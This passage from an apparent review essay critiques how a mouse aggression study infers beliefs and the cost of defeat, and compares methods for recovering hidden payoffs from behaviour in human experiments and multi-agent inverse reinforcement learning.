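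Shuvaev and colleagues point out that most of their models have the same number of parameters, so the AIC and BIC penalties cancel and only the difference in log-likelihood remains. The exception is Rescorla-Wagner, which they count as having three fewer parameters because it has no uncertainties about strength and no outcome confidence. Over the 88 training mice, the belief model's log-likelihood is 11.4 nats higher than Rescorla-Wagner's. This advantage falls to 8.4 nats after the AIC penalty and 2.3 after the BIC penalty.

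Held-out scores do not need a penalty for extra parameters, because fitting chance patterns in the training data does not improve predictions for new animals. This is a good reason to prefer held-out scores to AIC and BIC. AIC and BIC also sum the evidence over all the animals, so they share the weakness of the combined likelihood ratio.

### Would the true model win?

An observer can check any comparison on simulated data before trusting it, a method called model recovery. The observer simulates animals from each candidate model, runs the entire comparison on them, and counts how often the model that generated the data scores best. Shuvaev and colleagues used simulations to test whether their procedure could reconstruct beliefs, but they report no test of whether it picks the right model.

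The worked example suggests that comparing models on held-out animals might not easily distinguish a Rescorla-Wagner agent from a two-hypothesis agent. With a learning rate of 0.512, the Rescorla-Wagner agent behaves exactly like the two-hypothesis agent until it has fought twice. If half of the two-hypothesis agents really are stronger than their opponents, they attack in both of their first two encounters with an opponent that always attacks only about 11% of the time. Even then, the two models usually make similar predictions for the third encounter. With three encounters per animal, an observer would need more than 4,000 animals for the data to favour the true model by 20 to 1.

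Other histories would be far more informative. After losing four mutual attacks and then winning one, the two-hypothesis agent attacks with probability 0.02 and the Rescorla-Wagner agent with probability 0.31. About ten animals with this history would be enough to identify the two-hypothesis agent. Such histories are rare because animals that keep losing soon stop attacking, but an experimenter could make them more common by giving losers much lighter opponents.

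The real models differ in more ways than these two agents do, so 4,000 is not an estimate for the mice. But the calculation shows how a comparison can end in a tie even when the models describe quite different animals.

### Traces of beliefs in the brain

Because the behaviour could not distinguish belief learning from reward learning, Shuvaev and colleagues measured c-Fos, a gene that becomes active in neurons that have recently fired, throughout the brains of 54 of the experimental mice and 18 controls. This gave one measurement per mouse, taken at the end of its participation. They then calculated how strongly activity in each voxel, a small cube of the brain image, correlated across mice with their reconstructed final beliefs.

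Primary beliefs correlated significantly with activity in parts of the hypothalamus and in the parabrachial nucleus. Secondary beliefs correlated significantly with activity in more regions, including the septal nuclei and the preoptic areas. Earlier studies had linked some of these regions to aggression. Of the voxels correlated with either model's beliefs, 77% were correlated only with 1-ToM's, 8% only with 0-ToM's, and 15% with both.

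These percentages are weaker evidence for 1-ToM than they seem, because 1-ToM has four sets of beliefs and 0-ToM has two, so each voxel had twice as many chances to correlate with 1-ToM beliefs. Altogether, 92% of the voxels correlated with 1-ToM beliefs and 23% with 0-ToM beliefs. This four-to-one ratio is larger than the number of variables alone would suggest, but a voxel count does not measure how well either model explains the activity.

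The controls are more persuasive. Body weights and fight outcomes had no substantial correlates, and neither did beliefs shuffled among the winners or among the losers. Being a winner or a loser had many correlates, but they only partly overlapped with those of the beliefs. So the reconstructed beliefs seem to capture something about individual mice beyond whether they won or lost.

The correlates of the Rescorla-Wagner values, by contrast, mostly coincided with those of being a winner or a loser. Shuvaev and colleagues take this as support for the belief model. It is some support, but a mouse's action values settle quickly once it always attacks or always defends. After that, the values indicate little more than whether the mouse is a winner, even if it did learn from reward. The beliefs also depend on body weight and on each opponent, so they vary more between mice and can correlate with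 more things.

Caution is also warranted because mice at different stages of the experiment differ in stress, wounds and physical effort as well as in beliefs, and because c-Fos can respond to factors other than neural activity. The secondary beliefs were also reconstructed least accurately in simulations, with correlations to the true values as low as 0.34. A correlation across animals at a single moment cannot show whether a belief changed after a fight, as the updating model predicts.

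Recordings over time come closer to testing this. *Neural Dynamics of Belief and Value Computations Guiding Strategic Social Decisions* recorded people's brain activity with scalp electrodes during a competitive game. It identified successive stages of activity that matched updating beliefs about the opponent, updating second-order beliefs, and comparing the available actions.

Even a reliable brain signal may not drive an animal's choice. In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, Aloor, Sit and colleagues trained mice to play against an opponent that exploited any regularity in their behaviour. As they learned, the mice moved towards nearly random play. Signals of the latest reward remained strong in the cortex, but they stopped predicting what the mouse would do next. A belief signal in a fighting mouse could likewise have no effect on its decision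 to attack. To show that it does have an effect, an experimenter would have to find that the signal predicts the next attack, or that changing the signal changes the attack.

### Later studies of belief and reward learning

*What can mice teach us about football?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025) describes an experiment at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London that shows how much a reward learner can reproduce. Each mouse first learned alone that one visual pattern on the floor of an eight-sided arena marked a large reward and another marked a small one. Two mice then entered together, and only the first to reach either patch got a reward. In competition, the mice chose the large reward less often, and they changed their behaviour more when the opponent was fast.

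The researchers also simulated a "socially blind" learner that could not detect its opponent, only that its rewards sometimes failed to arrive. Like the mice, it shifted towards the small reward in competition and back again when alone, so this shift by itself does not show that the mice were reasoning about the opponent. But the learner could not reproduce the mice's sensitivity to where the opponent was on each trial. The preprint, *Mice dynamically adapt to opponents in competitive multi-player games*, concludes that simple reward learning cannot explain how the mice adapted.

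The mice in this experiment could see a relevant cue about the opponent before they chose, and the observer recorded it. The fight records contain no such cue except body weight, and the fitted model suggests that mice hardly use their opponent's weight. Filming the minutes before the partition is removed might provide a better one. If a mouse's attacks depend on its opponent's behavior that day, after controlling for the mouse's own past results, a pure reward learner cannot fully explain them.

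Inferred beliefs are more credible if they match something other than the choices used to fit the model. *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* inferred what monkeys in a non-cooperative task predicted about each other and found that these predictions correlated with the monkeys' social rank.

In people, the answer seems to vary with age and with the game. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to adaptively cooperate through social interactions during childhood and adolescence*, had 198 children and adolescents aged 5 to 17 play Chicken, a version of Hawk-Dove in which two drivers approach a crossing and either swerve or go straight. One opponent went straight 70% of the time and the other 30%. The participants believed they were playing other children, but a program made the opponents' choices.

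The reward model updated the value of each action from its results, as Rescorla-Wagner does. The belief model tracked how often each opponent swerved, which corresponds to the attack expectation in the fight game. Reward learning fitted better up to grades 1 and 2, and belief learning in grades 4 to 9. The evidence was mixed in grades 10 to 12. Zhang and colleagues call the differences modest and warn that some diagnostics for their scores were not ideal.

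Their checks were more thorough than those of the mouse study in two respects. A model recovery analysis showed that the main types of model could be told apart. They also included a baseline with a fixed preference for one action and no learning, the kind of temperament model the mouse study lacks, and models with learning outperformed it. Even so, the winning models predicted choices poorly. From grade 4 upwards, their scores correspond to an average probability of about 0.53 for the choice a child actually made, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

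After the game, Zhang and colleagues asked the children which action each opponent had chosen more often. In grades 1 and 2, 82% answered correctly for both opponents, compared with 67% in grades 4 and 5. So most of the younger children had correct beliefs about their opponents, although a model without beliefs described their choices better. A reward-learning model's better fit to a player's actions is therefore poor evidence that the player has no beliefs, and this presumably applies to mice too.

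Models with second-order beliefs did not perform best in any age group. But the opponents in this game followed fixed odds and never reacted to the child, so the child had nothing to gain from thinking about what the opponents expected.

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi used opponents that did react. In one experiment, 64 adults played a competitive game against each other in two blocks of 100 rounds. The payoffs put reward learning and belief learning in conflict. In equilibrium, one of the two players should choose the action with the largest possible payoff least often, so a player who simply pursued large rewards was easy to exploit.

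Plain reward learning fit best for fewer than 10% of the players. A model in which players consider how their own past choices influence the opponent fit best for most of them, and simpler models fit best for about a third. In the disadvantaged role, players whose choices fit the more sophisticated model better also stayed closer to equilibrium and lost by less.

The sophisticated model contains the simpler belief model as a special case, so it can never fit the same data worse. The shares therefore depend on how the comparison penalized the extra parameter, which the main text does not explain. The link with performance is more reassuring, because if the sophisticated model only fitted noise, we would not expect it to fit better specifically for the players who did better.

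## Checking the method where the payoffs are known

Two sets of payoffs that predict the same actions get the same held-out likelihood, so a good score does not show that the estimated costs are right. A direct check requires a game whose payoffs the experimenter chose. The experimenter hides some of them from the estimation method, then compares the estimates with the true values. Nobody can do this with a mouse's cost of defeat, but researchers have done it with people and with artificial agents.

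### One concealed payoff in games between people

The human data come from experiments that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. People played 12 two-player games with two moves per player. In each of the 108 sessions, four people always chose between Up and Down, and four others always chose between Left and Right. The experimenters gave them the full payoff table, re-matched them at random in each of 200 rounds, and paid them according to the points they earned.

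Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, hid one of a game's eight payoffs and estimated it from how often the players in a session made each move. They repeated this for every payoff in every session, which gave 864 estimates to compare with the true payoffs. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, ran the same test on four more methods.

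One session of the first game shows how the methods work. These are the payoffs of the player who chose between Up and Down, with the concealed one written as x, and the share of rounds that ended in each cell:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | x points (7% of rounds) | 0 points (4%) |
| **Down** | 9 points (61%) | 10 points (28%) |

The opponent played Left 68% of the time, so Down was worth 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32 points on average, and Up was worth 0.68x.

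The Nash method assumes the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. A player who uses both moves must then be indifferent between them, so 0.68x = 9.32 and x = 13.7. This calculation uses only the opponent's frequencies and ignores the player's own. The player chose Up in just 11% of rounds, which suggests Up was worth less than Down.

The quantal response method does use this fact. It assumes softmax choice, so the log-odds of Up equal the choice sharpness times the difference in average payoff. Solving for x gives a closed formula:

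x = [V − w(1 − L) + ln(U/(1 − U))/λ]/L

Here L and U are the observed frequencies of Left and Up, V is the average payoff of Down, w is the payoff of Up against Right, and λ is the choice sharpness. In this session ln(0.11/0.89) = −2.09 and w = 0. With Noti's value of λ = 1.05, the estimate is

x = (9.32 − 2.09/1.05)/0.68 = 10.8

The true payoff was 10. The Nash estimate is what the same formula gives when the choice sharpness is infinite.

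The estimate depends heavily on λ. Halving λ lowers the estimate to 7.8, and doubling it raises the estimate to 12.2. The value of 1.05 came from fitting the quantal response model to these same experiments with all the payoffs known. Because the 12 games share a single λ, it contains little information about any one payoff, but an observer of real fights has no λ fitted to known payoffs.

### Players who learn in an unknown way

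Both methods assume the players have settled into an equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that players learn reasonably well. They measure learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned on average by playing the best single move in every round against the same opponents. Many learning rules make regret small over a long series of rounds, so the observer does not need to know which rule a player follows. Assuming small regret is also weaker than assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which players have no regret.

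For each possible value of the hidden payoff, the observer calculates how much regret the player would have had if that value were true. Nekipelov and colleagues call a value together with an error ε rationalizable if this regret is at most ε, so the set of possible values widens as ε grows. They applied the method to Microsoft's auctions for advertisements beside search results, and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% less than a click was worth to them. The true worth of a click was unknown, so they could not use the auction data to check whether these estimates were right.

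Nisan and Noti's test could. In the session above, if x were 13, the player would have earned 9.20 points per round. Always playing Down would have earned 9.32, so the regret for x = 13 is 0.12. The simplest estimate of x is the value with the lowest regret. In two-by-two games this is always the Nash estimate, which here is 13.7, or 13 if the observer considers only whole numbers.

But the regret is far from symmetric around its lowest point. It rises by only 0.07 for each point that x falls below 13.7, and by 0.61 for each point above it. If x were 10, the mistake would have been playing Up, which the player did in only 11% of rounds, whereas if x were 16, it would have been playing Down, which the player did in the other 89%. Nisan and Noti's quantal regret method therefore averages over all possible values of x, weighting each by exp(−λ × regret), where λ is a "regret aversion" that they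 set to 3. The average is 10.2, closer to the truth than any other estimate.

### Errors and hit rates

Noti's four methods each assume a different equilibrium that allows for known features of human behaviour. The first is quantal response equilibrium. In an action-sampling equilibrium, players respond to a small sample of their opponents' past moves. In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare small samples of what each of their own moves earned. In an impulse-balance equilibrium, they are equally tempted to switch in either direction, with losses counted double.

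A hit is an estimate within 3 points of the truth, in games whose payoffs ran from 0 to 22:

| Method | Root mean squared error (session average) | Average error | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |
| Lowest regret | 3.25 | 2.84 | 75.0% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
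| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |

The row for lowest regret comes from Nisan and Noti, and the other rows come from Noti. All four behavioural methods had significantly lower squared errors than the Nash method. Quantal regret had the lowest errors, but its advantage over the behavioural methods was significant only against impulse balance.

The behavioural methods hit more often than quantal regret but have larger squared errors, because their estimates are usually very close but occasionally far off, and squaring gives the rare large errors a lot of weight. For example, a method that is off by 0.5 nine times and by 9 once has a hit rate of 90% and a root mean squared error of 2.9. A method that is off by 2 eight times and by 4 twice has a lower hit rate, 80%, but also a lower root mean squared error, 2.5.

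Some of the large errors seem to arise because the closed formula divides by L, the share of rounds in which the opponent made the relevant move. If the players' log-odds differ from the model's prediction by 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.7 points when L is 0.68 and by 4.8 points when L is 0.1. So a payoff that players rarely had a chance to receive is hard to estimate. Quantal regret avoids extreme answers because it averages over the whole range of possible payoffs.

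Limiting the payoff to between 0 and 22, the exact minimum and maximum in the experiments, helped every method considerably. Quantal regret still did more than pick the middle of the range, because when the regret aversion was close to zero and it did little more than that, its errors were large. When Noti widened the range to as much as 40, all the methods did worse, but the conclusions held except that impulse balance fell behind the Nash method.

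The ranking also depends on what else the observer knows. In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. When Nisan and Noti used this fact, the error in those games fell from 2.90 to 1.66 for the lowest-regret method and from 2.33 to 1.94 for quantal regret, so the lowest-regret method, which is simpler, became the more accurate of the two.

Pooling all the sessions of a game gives 6 or 12 times as many choices, but it reduced the error of quantal regret only from 2.29 to 2.01 and that of the Nash method from 3.41 to 3.12. If the errors were only sampling noise, they should have fallen by a factor of between 2.4 and 3.5. Most of the error must therefore come from people not behaving as the methods assume, and watching them for longer would not remove it. Using only a single player's 200 choices raised the errors to 2.95 for quantal regret and 4.72 for the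 Nash method.

Nisan and Noti repeated the comparison on simulated advertising auctions with 120 human bidders. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins to each bidder. In half of the sessions, bidding the true value was best whatever the others did. Theory's prediction about behaviour is clearest in this case, so the average bid should have been an excellent estimate of a bidder's value. It was within 6 coins of the true value for only 62% of the bidders, while the quantal regret estimate was that close for 82%.

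### Artificial agents with known rewards

With artificial agents, researchers can test a method while hiding the whole reward function from it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, trained agents on known rewards, recorded their behaviour, and tried to infer the rewards from the recordings. Their method estimates the long-run consequences of each action an agent can take, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. It then searches for rewards that make the recorded actions more attractive than the alternatives. They say they look for rewards compatible with the behaviour and do not claim to find the unique true ones.

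One of the three test environments, Simple Push, is competitive. A "good" agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary tries to push it away. The next table compares MA-UITD with two earlier methods, MA-AIRL and MAMQL, in the version where agents choose from a fixed list of actions. The first two columns show how well the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones in episodes not used for training. The last two show the true reward agents earned when they imitated the recorded behaviour. The original agents earned 0.72 as the adversary and −7.23 as the good agent.

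| Method | Reward correlation, adversary | Reward correlation, good agent | Reward earned as adversary | Reward earned as good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-UITD | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.59 | −7.32 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.18 | 0.58 | −0.04 | −7.89 |
| MAMQL | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −7.44 |

MAMQL imitated both agents fairly well, and better than MA-AIRL did, but its inferred rewards were almost unrelated to the true ones. It is therefore risky to judge inferred rewards by held-out likelihood, because a method can reproduce what players do without finding out what they want. A method can even imitate players better than another does while inferring their rewards less accurately.

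*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), which introduced MAMQL, reported that it improved on earlier methods, often by more than two to five times, including in reward recovery. Each method therefore did best in tests run by its own developers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tuned the settings of all three methods, but a comparison by someone with no method of their own would be more convincing.

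Correlation is also a lenient standard. The four payoffs of the fight game for the mice are 1, 0, −0.3 and −3 in the preprint's estimates and 1, 0, −3 and −10 in the published ones. With the four payoffs weighted equally, the two sets have a correlation of 0.98, even though both costs are much larger in the published set. We could therefore infer very little about the size of a cost from a correlation of 0.56 or 0.85.

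MA-UITD assumes that each agent correctly predicts how the others behave, so it doesn't have to infer beliefs along with rewards. Its developers leave that joint inference to future work. They also applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to meet to get a reward, and inferred that the followers valued being close to their partner more than the leaders did. As with the fighting mice, there was no known true reward to compare this with.

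Recovery can be very good when the agents follow the assumed model exactly. In Virk and colleagues' simulated zero-sum games, the errors shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. They did not shrink this way with people, which suggests that tests on simulated agents greatly overstate how accurate the estimates would be for real players. The mouse study's own recovery tests also used simulated agents.

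Chen, Hajiaghayi and colleagues developed *PIE*, a payoff inference method, to study terrorist groups, and tested it on artificial players. They gave the players random payoffs and had them choose their best response to each of many randomly generated situations. They then tried three ways of choosing one set of payoffs from the many that roughly fitted the actions, and the results depended heavily on which they used. The best, based on a standard classification algorithm, had a median correlation of 0.73 with the true payoffs, and still 0.66 when 30% of the actions were random. The second reached about 0.45 at its best and was close to useless with 10% random actions. The third reached about 0.22. The best one had an advantage because it assumed payoffs of the same linear form that had generated the data. For the real groups, Chen and colleagues could check only how well the inferred payoffs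 predicted behaviour.

### What this implies for the cost of defeat

The human tests were easier than the mouse problem in almost every respect. The methods had to estimate only one of the eight payoffs, and they had 200 choices per player. The players knew the payoff table, and the methods could use the opponents' observed choice frequencies as the players' expectations. The mouse study had to estimate two costs, as well as the choice sharpness and the animals' beliefs, from five scored actions per mouse. Even in the human tests, about one estimate in five was off by more than 3 points.

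The two-hypothesis agent shows how the methods would carry over. Suppose its win belief stays at 0.5, which is also its true chance of winning, and its opponent always attacks. With A = 3, α = 0.5 and a choice sharpness of 2, it attacks 27% of the time. An observer with a very long record who knows everything except A, and possibly the choice sharpness, would get these estimates:

| Method | Estimated cost of defeat (true value 3) |
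|---|---|
| Nash, or lowest regret | 2 |
| Quantal response, assuming a sharpness of 1 | 4 |
| Quantal response, assuming a sharpness of 2 | 3 |
| Quantal response, assuming a sharpness of 4 | 2.5 |
| Quantal regret, with possible costs from 0 to 10 | 3.4 |
| Quantal regret, with possible costs from 0 to 20 | 3.7 |

The Nash estimate is too low for the same reason it was too high in the first game. It treats an agent that clearly prefers one move as indifferent. Quantal regret moves the estimate in the right direction, but how far depends on the assumed range and the regret aversion. Raising the regret aversion from 3 to 10 lowers the first of its two estimates from 3.4 to 2.5. The experimenters knew a sensible range in Selten and Chmura's games, but nobody knows one for how much a mouse dreads defeat.

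Rarely received payoffs are a problem here too. With a choice sharpness of 3, an error of 0.5 in the log-odds moves the estimate of A by 0.7 if the opponent attacks half the time and the win belief is 0.5. The same error moves the estimate by 6.7 if the opponent attacks a quarter of the time and the win belief is 0.9. The choices of confident animals facing timid opponents therefore provide the least information about how bad defeat is for them.

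Regret has one advantage for studying fights, which is that the observer needs no model of the animal's beliefs. But the observer does need to know how the fights that never took place would have ended. Suppose an animal meets a certain attacker 20 times, attacks and loses three times, and then defends 17 times. Its true chance of winning each fight is 0.1, and α is 0.5. If the observer allows an average regret of up to 0.1 per encounter, the cost of defeat must lie between 0.54 and 1.17. If the true cost is 3, the observer must allow 0.375 to include it, and the range then runs from 0.18 to 3. The animal lost the three early fights while finding out its chances, and in such a short record those defeats make a fast learner look like an animal that hardly minds losing. It is reasonable to assume low regret after 1,500 auctions, but not after a few days of fighting.

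An observer who can add a known payoff to an unknown game can fix the scale better. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies whether an outsider can learn the payoffs of no-regret players by paying them based on their actions. If a payment of 0.5 for attacking raises an agent's probability of attack from 0.27 to 0.5, the log-odds of attack rise by 1, so the agent's choice sharpness is 2. With a mouse, the payment might be food, and the inferred payoffs would be in units of food.

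Payments cannot reveal the payoffs completely, though. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) points out that payoffs are learnable only up to amounts that depend on the opponents' actions alone. In a fight, one such amount would be the harm an attack does however the animal responds. This harm never affects the choice between attack and defence, so paying the animal for either choice cannot reveal it. Payments also would not show what the animal believes about its chances.

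Some researchers estimate a set of possible payoffs instead of a single value. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) aims to recover every payoff function compatible with the observed play, and Liao and colleagues construct a set that, with enough data, contains all the feasible rewards with high probability. A recovery test would measure how often the set contains the true payoffs and how wide it is. For the mice, a range of costs from 3 to 10 that passed such a test would be more useful than an estimate of 10 ± 1 that had not.

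The most relevant test would be a fight game between people, played for points. The experimenters would give each player a hidden strength, set the cost of defeat, A, at 3 for some groups and 10 for others, and copy the mouse study's schedule of 22 encounters, including the regrouping at the end. They would then fit the full model to the same five days without using the known costs. If the estimates for the two costs overlapped, there would be little reason to trust the method when it estimates a mouse's cost of defeat at 10 rather than 3. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because people who can read a payoff table may follow the model more closely than mice do.
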